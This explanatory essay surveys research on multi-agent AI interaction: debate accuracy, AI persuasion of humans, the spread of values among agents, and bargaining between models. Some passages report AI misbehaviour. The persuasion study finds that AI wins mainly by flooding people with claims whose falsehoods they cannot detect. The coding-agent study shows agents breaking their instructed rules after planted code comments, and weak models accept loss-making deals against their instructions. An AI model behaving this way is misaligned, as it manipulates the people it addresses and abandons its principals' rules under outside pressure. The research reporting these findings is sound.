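*CRAwDAD* (2025) had two models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, debate causal reasoning problems. DeepSeek-R1 initially scored lower and was also more likely to accept its partner's answer when challenged. Debate corrected wrong answers far more often than it changed right answers to wrong ones, so influence mostly went to the model with the right answer. But both models were generally as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, and Qwen3's answers tended to look persuasive to a non-expert even when they were wrong.

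In larger groups, agents also face pressure from the majority. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents solving logic problems ended up correct more than 97 percent of the time when they started in a correct majority. When the group's consensus was wrong, stronger models were more likely to correct it, but they still usually failed. Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected the mistake in 34.4 percent of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

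A strong model doesn't necessarily make its teammates better either. In one comparison, agents corrected their errors 80 percent of the time when GPT-5 mini supplied the arguments, and 93 percent of the time when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini did. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* suggests that weaker models can't judge the quality of the reasoning they receive.

Weaker models can also sway stronger ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), small language models judged whether answers were correct. Qwen3-4B was right in 87.81 percent of cases on its own. When it debated with two weaker models, the group was right in 84.52 percent, the best result for any mix of different models. Three copies of Qwen3-4B with different amounts of randomness scored 87.04 percent, so most of the loss seems to come from the weaker partners and a small part from debate itself. Even among the copies, when they initially disagreed, the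 correct agent gave up its answer in response to wrong arguments in 35 to 40 percent of cases.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that debate sometimes failed to help groups even when strong models outnumbered weak ones, and that it always lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA. Bause and colleagues found that, with identical instructions, discussion changed accuracy on CommonsenseQA by between −1 and +0.7 percentage points compared with averaging the opening opinions. On MMLU-Pro, it raised accuracy by about 2 to 4 points.

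Voting can work better than debate. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), debate between small models of mixed ability was less accurate than a vote on their original answers, by about 1 point in groups of three and about 2 points in pairs. Weighting each vote by the model's accuracy when working alone widened the gap to 1.4 points in groups of three and 3.4 points in pairs. Giving competent models more influence improved the results, but it worked best when the experimenters assigned that influence based on a track record. In debate, models have to gain influence through argument, and weak models can be persuasive too.

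### People against AI persuaders

People can also be the weaker party. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments, across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI system that tried to raise the rating, and then rated the proposal again. As a baseline, other participants chatted with an AI about something non-political.

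The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten proposals themselves and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The best persuaders could win £1,000. Some debaters later returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points above baseline) | AI's lead over them (points) |
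|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with the AI in their own experiment, and the other rows use an average over three experiments. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

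The AI's advantage came mainly from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the experimental conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders had made false claims.

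In the fourth experiment, the AI and 18 canvassers from a professional fundraising firm asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

Most of this influence faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect of a single conversation is therefore weak evidence of lasting dominance, though an AI that talks to the same people every week might have a more lasting influence.

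The persuaders also had a fixed goal, and nobody tried to change their minds, so the experiments measure how much people change their views but not how much an AI would change its position in a real deliberation. The AI's goal came from the researchers' instructions, and Hackenburg and colleagues accordingly worry that power could flow to whoever can use the best systems or decides which positions the systems will argue for. They add that cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

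### When should the more competent agent have more influence?

Unequal influence isn't always a problem. Suppose the lake committee has to choose among four estimates of how fast the lake drains with the sluice open. West, which runs the sluice, gives the correct estimate a probability of 70 percent and the other three 10 percent each. North, East and South share a misconception. Each gives 55 percent to the same wrong estimate and 15 percent to each of the others, including the correct one.

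If the delegates have equal influence, the group gives the correct option about 29 percent and the wrong one about 44 percent, so it picks the wrong one. West is the most confident delegate, at 0.32 on the scale of Bause and colleagues, compared with 0.15 for the others. If the delegates follow whoever is most confident, they follow West and choose correctly. This benefits all four countries, because they all need to know how fast the lake drains.

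Bause and colleagues give a general condition for a group to beat its best member. If error is the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the truth, the expected error of a weighted average equals the weighted average of the members' errors, minus a term for how much the members differ. A group can therefore reduce its error by giving more weight to whoever knows most about the question and by keeping a variety of views. It beats its best member when the combined gains from both exceed the error added by sometimes following the wrong agent.

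Relying on one delegate can work better than averaging them all, even if the group often picks the wrong one. Suppose each of the four delegates is an expert on a quarter of the questions and assigns the right option a 90 percent probability on those. On the rest, each considers all four options equally likely. By the formula in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, relying on one delegate has a lower expected error than averaging all four as long as the group picks a non-expert less than about 61 percent of the time. The threshold is this high because the non-experts recognize that they don't know the answer. If delegates are confident and wrong, deferring to one in the same way can be worse than weighting all four equally, and both CRAwDAD and the persuasion experiments give reason to expect such cases.

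This defence of unequal influence requires a correct answer that is the same for everyone, and a dispute about values doesn't have one in the relevant sense. Suppose all four countries agree on every fact about the lake, but North wants the water at 10 metres and the others want it at 5. If North has all the influence, the level will be 10 metres, which is exactly what North wants and 5 metres from what the others want. North's influence hasn't corrected any error. Even if North's engineers were twice as good, East would still have no reason to want a higher level.

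Some agents may also reason better about values, by noticing contradictions in what others want or foreseeing what they would regret. That's a good reason to listen to them, but East can judge their advice by its own values and reject it if it doesn't help. Someone who believes that moral questions have objective answers might want the wisest agent to decide, but that agent would be hard to identify. We can score past forecasts of the water level, but we can't score judgments about what the lake is for in the same way, because there are no agreed answers to compare them with. A high score in mathematics or law is poor evidence of wisdom about that question.

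The naming game is the clearest evidence that more capable agents can have more influence for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Whether the values of AI models shift in the same way needs to be tested separately.

Most real decisions mix facts and values, as the policy proposals in the persuasion experiments did. The committee could rely on West's expertise about how fast the lake drains and still give each country a fixed say over what the water level should be. This only works if the delegates can tell facts from preferences. An agent that is trusted on the facts can present a preference as a fact, and a delegate who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes will have trouble noticing when it does.

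## Do agents' values change through interaction, and do minority values survive?

Talking can change what water level a delegate favors without changing what they want from the lake. Values usually change more slowly, often from one generation to the next, as children learn from their parents and other people. In an influential economic model of this process, a minority's values can survive indefinitely alongside those of a much larger group. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether interacting with each other changes AI models' values.

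### Why a minority can keep its values

Suppose some families around the lake want to export fish and the others want a nature reserve. In the model that Bisin and Verdier (2001) proposed in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, each family has one parent and one child. The parent tries to pass on their own values and succeeds with some probability. If the attempt fails, the child copies a randomly chosen adult, who may have either set of values. Let q be the exporters' share of the population, d₁ the success rate of exporting parents and d₂ that of the other parents. Then

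rate of change of q = q × (1 − q) × (d₁ − d₂)

If the success rates are fixed, the group with the higher rate eventually takes over completely, even if the rates are 31 and 30 percent.

Bisin and Verdier instead let parents choose how hard to try. Parents care about their children but judge the children's lives by their own values, so an exporter would rather raise an exporter. Call the strength of this preference V₁ for exporters and V₂ for reserve supporters. It measures how attached each group is to its values. Effort only makes a difference if the child would otherwise have copied someone from the other group, which has a probability of 1 − q for an exporter's child and q for a reserve supporter's. If the cost of trying is half the square of the success rate, the best choices are

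d₁ = V₁(1 − q) and d₂ = V₂q

When exporters make up 90 percent of the population, they can mostly leave the job to their neighbours. Reserve supporters can't, so they try harder. The shares stop changing when both groups succeed equally often, which happens at

q = V₁ / (V₁ + V₂)

Two equally attached groups each end up with half the population. If exporters are three times as attached, they end up with 75 percent and the other group keeps 25 percent. The starting shares don't affect this result as long as both groups exist, so even exporters who start with 99 percent of the population would fall to 75 percent.

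A material advantage also raises a group's share of the population, but not to 100%. If the groups were equally attached to their values but exporters had twice as many children, exporters would settle at two thirds of the population. If parents couldn't adjust their effort to pass on their values, larger families alone would let exporters take over completely.

At the stable shares, the two groups' efforts to shape their children's values cancel out. If all parents stopped, the shares would stay the same, but if only one group stopped, it would gradually disappear. Bisin and Verdier therefore find that parents put too many resources into these efforts.

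Survival also doesn't guarantee influence. If the families vote on the water level, a minority of 25 percent can lose every time.

### When one set of values takes over

Coexistence depends on parents being able to pass on their values without much help. In a variant that Bisin and Verdier call "It takes a village to raise a child", a parent's effort works only if a randomly chosen role model shares the parent's values. Parents in a small group mostly fail because few role models agree with them. By their equations, exporters take over if their initial share is above V₂/(V₁ + V₂) and disappear if it is below, where V₁ is how attached exporters are to their values and V₂ is how attached the other group is to its own. If both groups are equally attached, the initial majority takes over. If exporters are three times as attached, they take over from any initial share above 25 percent.

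Blending values has a similar effect. *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission* (Bisin and Verdier, 2023) reviews models in which a child's values are a fixed mixture of the parent's and society's. In a well-connected population, everyone's values converge, as opinions do in DeGroot averaging.

Minorities also fare worse when there are more than two groups. Suppose there are four groups, one of them three times as attached to its values as each of the others. If parents again try harder the rarer their group is, the shares settle at 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent. But if one of the smaller groups is only half as attached as the other two, it disappears, because even when its parents try their hardest, they pass on their values less often than the average parent. The remaining groups settle at about 71, 14 and 14 percent. Equal shares, which the 2023 review gives as the stable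 outcome for any number of groups, follow from the equations only if all groups are equally attached to their values.

The review also describes a model in which moderates can die out. It has two extreme groups and a moderate group between them. The moderates die out if extremist parents would mind their child joining the opposite extreme at least twice as much as they would mind the child becoming a moderate. Extremist parents then have more to lose than moderate parents, so they try harder to pass on their values.

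Bisin and Verdier's survey *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization* cites widespread evidence that ethnic and religious traits persist across generations. This evidence doesn't settle which version fits real societies, because traits would persist if minorities made a greater effort to pass them on, but also if groups hardly mixed.

AI models don't raise children, and when developers select agents by performance, nothing makes anyone work harder to preserve a set of values as it becomes rarer. Such selection therefore seems closer to the version with fixed success rates, in which one set of values takes over.

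### How far do AI models move towards each other's values?

In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) tested how far a change in one AI agent's stated values spreads to others. They took 56 values from the Schwartz Value Survey, a psychology questionnaire, and generated ten yes-or-no questions for each. One question about equality was whether everyone should have the same opportunities in society. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 10 for how strongly it endorsed the value.

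To measure the susceptibility of a single agent, they had it read answers from five others, some with instructions to strongly endorse or reject the value. If x is the average score of the answers it read and y the score of its own answer, then

y = βx + c

where β is the agent's susceptibility. An agent with a β of 0.5 moves half a point when its peers move by one.

Their measure for a whole network, *system susceptibility*, is the change in the final output divided by the size of the push given to one agent. If a push of 6 points changes the final output by 1.2 points, system susceptibility is 0.2.

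Average susceptibility (β) was 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.41 for GPT-4o, 0.45 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.56 for Qwen3-8B and 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B. Model size doesn't explain this order well, since Gemma is more than three times as large as Qwen but slightly more susceptible.

β depended even more on which value was involved. Qwen3-8B had a β of about 1 for detachment from worldly concerns and for preserving one's public image. Its average β was 0.45 for values concerned with the welfare of others and of nature, compared with about 0.61 for the other three broad groups of values.

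Small differences in β compound when answers pass through several agents. If the equation held exactly, a one-point shift would shrink to β³ points after three steps, which is 0.94 for a β of 0.98, 0.21 for 0.59 and 0.02 for 0.28. When Liu and colleagues passed answers through successive layers of agents, shifts in highly susceptible values persisted, while shifts in the least susceptible ones soon faded.

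Average system susceptibility also depended on the shape of the network, and was 0.21 in a mesh, 0.16 in a chain, 0.13 in a star and 0.11 in a tree. Pushing a central agent had more effect than pushing one at the edge, and an agent was harder to push if it also heard from many unaffected peers. An agent's position therefore affects how much it influences the values others express, though even in the mesh only about a fifth of the push reached the final output.

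These results cover what agents say while they can see other agents' answers. The instructions told agents to examine those answers and then give an updated one, which encourages some change. Liu and colleagues also tested peers who sounded confident but expressed no particular value. The agents' scores varied by 1.9 points, compared with 6.1 when the peers argued for or against the value, so about a third of the movement may be general deference to confident peers. Liu and colleagues say their measures cover expressed values, so we can't tell from them whether an agent would give the same answer later on its own.

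In another, more realistic task, one agent planned an opinion article, a second drafted it and a third revised it. Only the planner had instructions to value detachment. On a scale from 1 to 7, the final article scored 6.89 for endorsing detachment, compared with 3.00 when the planner had no such instruction. The drafter and reviser could have produced this result without adopting the planner's values, because the drafter's job was to write up the outline and the reviser had instructions not to add new claims. An agent that controls an early step can therefore have a lot of influence without persuading the other agents.

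### Little drift, but a distorted population

Longer interactions might have more effect. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) created about 1,200 personas based on respondents to the World Values Survey. Each persona had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and one from survival (an emphasis on security) to self-expression. Each took part in about six conversations, on topics such as retirement ages and water limits for farmers. After every conversation, it stored a summary it could use in later ones.

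Another AI model then judged which values each persona had expressed. The strict standard required a persona to lean clearly towards its assigned side, while the lenient one also accepted a balanced position. Atif and colleagues counted a persona as faithful if it met the standard in its first two conversations, and as having drifted if its position over the whole series was different.

| Model | Faithful at the start, strict | Drifted, strict | Drifted, lenient | Traditional and survival-oriented at the end |
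|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 1.0% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% | 39.2% |

Few personas drifted, but the population still differed greatly from the one Atif and colleagues had assigned. They had assigned both traditional and survival-oriented values to only 10.3 percent of personas. The share with balanced positions on both scales fell from 19.8 percent to between 6.6 and 13.0 percent, depending on the model.

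The mismatch is more likely to come from each model's own tendencies overriding the persona than from a growing group converting the moderates. Most of it was there from the first two conversations, before the personas had much chance to influence one another. Several rare combinations of values also became more common, which wouldn't happen if a majority were simply absorbing the minorities. Probine and colleagues found a similar pull towards a model-specific opinion.

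The wording of the persona also affected how faithfully agents expressed their assigned values. When Atif and colleagues left out the demographic details, strict faithfulness rose to 71 percent for GPT-4o and 68 percent for Gemini, but only to 39 percent for Gemma. They ran this test on 82 personas chosen to cover all combinations of values evenly, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table. Personas told to be persuasive were less likely to express their assigned values.

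The percentages are rough because agreement between the AI judge and two human annotators was only 0.41, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the judge tended to mistake moderate views for traditional ones, that error alone could produce part of the distortion.

The low drift rates are also weak evidence that AI values are stable. A persona is a set of instructions, and repeatedly giving a model the same instructions encourages it to keep playing the same part. More than half of the personas didn't clearly express their assigned values to begin with, so there was often little expression of those values to lose.

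### Instructions against trained values

Values that a model acquires in training may be harder to change than values in its instructions. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between the two in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They gave coding agents a rule that favoured one value over another, followed by 12 programming tasks in random order. In some runs, the code contained comments with reasons to break the rule, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a warning about regulators.

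One rule required agents to export user data without anonymizing it. GPT-5 mini always followed this rule when there were no comments, but broke it almost every time once comments appealed to privacy. When the rule instead protected privacy and the comments argued for more useful data, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 almost never broke it. When a rule put speed ahead of a security check, GPT-5 mini complied under pressure at first, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in every run.

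Models differed in which values they kept. Grok Code Fast 1 moved away from privacy, exporting identifiable data in response to comments that this would help.

A preference for security or privacy can therefore survive much argument, while an instruction that conflicts with it may not. This is another reason to be careful with experiments that assign values by prompt, because an agent that gives up a persona's values after a discussion may only be returning to what its training favoured.

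Strong values can also make an agent easier to control. Saebo and colleagues point out that someone with access to the code could invent a security problem to stop an agent from following legitimate orders, without having to change the agent's values. But each agent in this experiment worked alone and faced comments written in advance, so we don't know whether agents in a group would use one another's values in this way.

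### Can a small minority overturn a convention?

Groups of agents also develop shared habits, and a few determined members can sometimes change them. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied a naming game in groups of 24 copies of one model. In every round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five rounds but wasn't told it belonged to a larger group. Groups of all four models tested still settled on a single letter, three of them by about the fifteenth round of play across the population.

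The agents in these groups were equally capable, but some letters won much more often than others. This happened even when individual agents had no measurable preference at first. When Llama 3.1 agents could choose only Q or M, they picked M 50.8 percent of the time initially and 56.3 percent by their third interaction.

The bias came from how agents reacted to failure. After failing with M and then Q, agents went back to M 85 percent of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, they went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. Testing a single agent before it has interacted with others would not reveal this bias.

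Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had already settled on a letter and added a *committed minority*, agents that always used the other letter. Once this minority was large enough, the whole group switched. The share needed ranged from 2 percent for Llama 3 70B (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 percent for Llama 2 70B. In an experiment with people that they cite, the threshold was about 25 percent.

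The 2 percent figure is an extreme case. Overturning a letter the model tended to avoid took fewer committed agents than overturning one it favoured, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their weaker letter without any committed agents. A tiny minority can therefore look powerful when it pushes a group in a direction the group was already inclined to go. The Llama 3 agents also had a shorter memory than the others, which makes the comparison between models less exact.

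Values may not behave like conventions. The lake committee's delegates might not care whether they record the water level in metres or feet, as long as everyone uses the same unit. A delegate who is alone in using feet therefore has a good reason to switch. This resembles the "village" version of Bisin and Verdier's model, in which a group does better the larger it is. But a family that wants a nature reserve gains nothing, by its own values, from coming to prefer fish exports. Being in the minority may lead it to work harder at passing on its values. Evidence that a few agents can change the label a group uses is therefore poor evidence that they could change what the group wants.

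### Changing power and values together

Few experiments vary both agents' values and their power. Minegishi and colleagues varied the agents' capability, but the labels in their naming game meant nothing to the agents. Atif and colleagues varied the personas' values but compared models in separate populations, so strong and weak models never interacted. *ValueFlow* comes closest because it varies both agents' positions in the network and the values they express, but the agents don't compete for resources or try to gain a better position.

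In real societies, power and values can affect each other. *A model of cultural transmission, voting and political ideology* (Bisin and Verdier, 2000) studies a population that decides by majority vote which goods the public should pay for. Parents' efforts to pass on their values affect who wins future votes, and the political outcomes affect how much effort parents make. The same starting point can lead to different futures, depending on which one families expect. Around the lake, two regions might begin with the same numbers of exporters and reserve supporters, equally attached to their values, and could still vote differently if families in each region expect a different side to win.

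## Do stronger agents gain more from each bargain?

Countries that can't change each other's values can still make deals. Suppose North could earn 100 million a year by shipping fish through the lake's outlet, but only if West opens the sluice for North's boats. They have to agree on how to divide the money. The split depends partly on each country's position, meaning what it could do without the deal, and partly on how well each negotiates. Powerful agents often have both a strong position and negotiating skill, so it's easy to mistake one for the other.

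### What an outside option is worth

An agent's *outside option* is what it gets if a negotiation fails. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed that two parties will choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over their outside options. If North gets x, and the outside options are d₁ for North and d₂ for West, they maximise

(x − d₁) × (100 − x − d₂)

Nash derived this rule from a few conditions that he thought any reasonable agreement should meet, such as leaving no money on the table and treating parties in identical positions alike. The product is largest when both sides gain equally, which gives

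x = (100 + d₁ − d₂) / 2

If neither country can earn anything without the other, they split the money 50/50. If North could earn 40 million by sending the fish by rail, a deal with West adds only 60 million. Each country gets half of that, so the split becomes 70/30. North gets more because it would now lose less than before if the talks failed, even though it negotiates no better and never has to use the railway.

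Each extra million in North's outside option adds half a million to what North gets from the deal, and so does each million that North can remove from West's outside option. LaCroix and O'Connor point out in *Power by Association* that Nash later treated outside options as the result of threats, so the ability to do harm also improves an agent's terms. If North can't damage West's outside option, its gain is limited, because West won't accept less than it would get on its own.

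In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argued that an outside option matters only if its owner would do better by taking it. North would rather have half of 100 million than 40 million from the railway, so West could ignore North's threat to leave.

| North's outside option | North's share by Nash's rule | North's share if only a credible exit counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
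| 40 | 70 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |

Their prediction did well against Nash's rule in the experiment. The 70/30 split is still a sensible forecast if North earns the 40 million while the talks continue, or if the talks could collapse at any moment against both sides' wishes.

People also tend to use a strong position less than Nash's rule predicts. *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) reports an experiment in which participants earned their outside options by doing a repetitive task and then bargained over a sum of money. Bargaining position had far less effect than predicted when each side made a single demand without seeing the other's and neither outside option exceeded half the money. Participants came close to fully exploiting their positions only when they could exchange offers freely and one of them had an outside option worth more than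 half. The habit of splitting evenly therefore protects the weaker party mostly when an even split still leaves the stronger party better off than no deal.

Patience is another source of advantage. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two parties take turns making offers, and delay makes the money worth less to them. Suppose each round of waiting reduces its value to 90 percent for North and to 40 percent for West. Each side offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless. If x is North's share when North proposes and y is West's share when West proposes, then

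1 − x = 0.4y and 1 − y = 0.9x

so x is about 0.94. If West were the patient one, North would get only 0.16 even when it proposed first. A rich agent can usually afford to wait longer, so wealth can improve its terms even if it negotiates no better than anyone else.

### The same goods with a stronger negotiator

An experiment to measure skill has to put agents of different ability in the same position. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) came close. In December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company, each with a budget of $100, let copies of its model Claude buy and sell their belongings for a week. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to trade and at what prices, and the agents then haggled without consulting anyone.

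Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model. In the other two, each person had a 50 percent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants didn't know which until they completed a survey. The agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

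In the mixed markets, people completed 2.07 more deals on average when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. This is a large difference, since participants in the real market averaged about 5.4 deals each. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did.

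Items were also 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell with Opus. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), so it's poor evidence that the choice of model doesn't affect the chance of a sale.

The price differences only transfer money between buyer and seller. Extra deals can benefit both sides, although an agent that buys an item takes it away from other buyers.

The price estimates are less reliable than the results for the number of deals. People in the mixed markets were randomly assigned a model, but the deals that went through were not a random sample. Anthropic acknowledges that if Opus agents found better opportunities, the estimates might overstate Opus's effect on price.

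People hardly noticed the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could be due to chance. People who don't notice they're getting worse terms have little reason to look for a better agent.

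Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction. The market lasted only a week and everyone started with the same budget, so the experiment can't show whether gains from bargaining compound.

### Does the advantage hold for other models?

In an earlier study, *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models from three developers bargain over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost.

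When DeepSeek-R1 played both buyer and seller, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1 percent. When weaker models replaced it as the seller, they took in about 9.5 percent less on average, and GPT-3.5 took in 14 percent less. Their profits must have fallen by a larger percentage, since the wholesale cost stayed the same. When weaker models replaced DeepSeek-R1 as the buyer, they paid 1 to 2 percent more.

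Zhu and colleagues conclude that the choice of seller matters more than the choice of buyer. Their setup may explain much of this, because a buyer that starts from a 6.1 percent discount has little to lose unless it pays more than the retail price, while a seller can lose its whole margin. In Anthropic's market, however, a better buyer was worth nearly as much as a better seller.

They also found that larger models in the Qwen2.5 family got better deals in both roles. The newer *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) finds the same pattern within a family, but not between companies. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low.

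GPT-5.2 got 52 percent of the joint profit when it bought from the weaker GPT-5 mini, while GPT-5 mini got only 35 percent when it bought from GPT-5.2. But general capability didn't predict which model would get more when the models came from different companies. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max each captured more than 98 percent of the possible joint profit when they bargained with copies of themselves, but when they sold to each other, Gemini kept 48 percent of the profit, GPT-5.2 kept 43 percent and Qwen3-Max only 27 percent.

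Bargaining position had an even larger effect. Liang and Xu told both agents how quickly delay would reduce each side's profit, as in Rubinstein's model. In negotiations between companies' top models, buyers got an 81 percent share when the seller was less patient and 46 percent when the buyer was. Among copies of the same model, patience accounted for 90 percent of the variation in shares that the experimental conditions explained. But the conditions together explained only about 15 percent of the total variation, so a single negotiation was still hard to predict.

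The models also split the profit more evenly than theory predicts, much as people do. In negotiations between copies of one model, theory predicted that impatient buyers would get about 13 percent, but they got 40 percent.

Weaker models' most obvious problem was accepting deals they should have refused. The least capable group agreed to loss-making contracts in 19.2 percent of negotiations, even though their instructions prohibited it. The most capable group never did when negotiating against copies of themselves. However, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* reports such losses even in a 2026 tournament among five frontier models, so high general capability doesn't reliably prevent them.

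Bargaining is partly a separate skill from general capability. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents information about what the other side wanted. The agents understood it but didn't reliably get better terms, and opening offers largely determined the final agreements. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a model with 30 billion parameters specifically to bargain as a buyer. It scored 0.77 on the study's reward measure, while Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters but didn't have this training, scored 0.34. A weaker agent may therefore catch up at bargaining without catching up at everything else.

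Realistic conditions might still favour stronger agents. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) compares eleven models on invented and real product data. Switching from invented to real data tended to improve the performance of the better half of the models and worsen that of the rest.

### The power to refuse

An agent that is good at asking for money can also be bad at refusing requests for it. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) had one agent try to raise money for a cause from another that held $100 and had instructions to keep as much as possible. In 1,049 games among fifteen agents, which agent held the money explained 47 percent of the variation in the amount transferred, and which agent asked for it explained 2 percent. Without the five most extreme agents, the figures were 22 and 4 percent.

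The holder gains no money from an agreement, so under Nash's rule it would give nothing. The game therefore tests resistance more than bargaining. The holders that gave away the least were mostly those that turned down the first request, and training could make a holder more or less likely to do this. After Sadab and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on persuasive conversations, the share it gave away rose from 12 to 84 percent. When they trained a smaller model on examples from two holders that never lost, its losses fell from 95 to 1 percent.

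### When the same agents meet again

Agents that meet repeatedly can influence what others do later by how they act now. The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player can force a fixed relationship between the two average scores, whatever the other player does. In one of their examples, the extorter cooperates with a probability of 11/13 after both cooperated, 1/2 after only the extorter cooperated, 7/26 after only the other player did, and 0 after both defected. In the long run,

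extorter's score − 1 = 3 × (other player's score − 1)

The other player's best reply is to cooperate every time. The extorter then cooperates in 7 out of 11 rounds and averages 3.73, compared with 1.91 for the other player. Both players do better than if both always defected, but the extorter gets three quarters of the combined gain.

The strategy needs no more resources than the other player has, and only enough memory for one round. It works because the other player adapts and the extorter doesn't. If the other player sees this and refuses to cooperate, both scores fall to 1. The extorter then loses three times as much as the other player, so refusing can be a good way to force better terms.

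Extortion also does poorly in a population where agents copy whatever strategy scores well. Two extorters end up defecting against each other forever and get 1 each. An extorter also gets only 1 against *tit for tat*, which cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last move. Players who use tit for tat get 3 with each other, so they do better on average and replace the extorters. Extorters can invade a population that always cooperates, but given the scores above, they stop spreading once they make up 4/9 of the population, because they then meet each other too often.

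Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found in 2013 that extortion doesn't last in reasonably large populations but can survive in very small ones. Extortion also does well between two separate populations, where it benefits the population that adapts more slowly. Four countries around a lake are a very small population, so the lake committee shouldn't count on evolution to remove extortion.

Learning agents can also shape how others learn. An ordinary learner looks for a better strategy against what the other agent is doing now. In 2018, Foerster, Chen and colleagues proposed a method called LOLA, in which an agent also considers how its own strategy will affect the other agent's next adjustment. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two strategies, V₁ is the first agent's expected score and Δθ₂ is the other agent's next learning step, then the first agent tries to increase

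V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

instead of V₁(θ₁, θ₂). In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learners usually ended up defecting against each other, while pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned to cooperate and to punish defection. Lu and colleagues extended the idea in 2022 to agents that shape others over longer periods. These agents learned to extort ordinary learners but cooperated with each other. The ability to shape others' learning is therefore most dangerous when only one side has it.

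### How one powerful member can help a whole group

Agents can benefit from bargaining power that they lack but another member of their group has. LaCroix and O'Connor simulated two groups of equal size whose members repeatedly divide 10 units. In each round, two agents each demand 4, 5 or 6 units. If the demands total 10 or less, each agent gets what it demanded. Otherwise, each gets its outside option. Every agent remembers the last few demands it faced from the other group and makes the demand that would have done best against them.

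Suppose an agent remembers one demand for 5 and three for 6. If its outside option is 0, demanding 4 each time would have brought it 16 in total, compared with 5 for demanding 5 and nothing for demanding 6, so it demands 4. If its outside option is 4, the totals are 16, 17 and 16, so it demands 5. It can demand more without threatening anyone because it still gets 4 when a deal fails.

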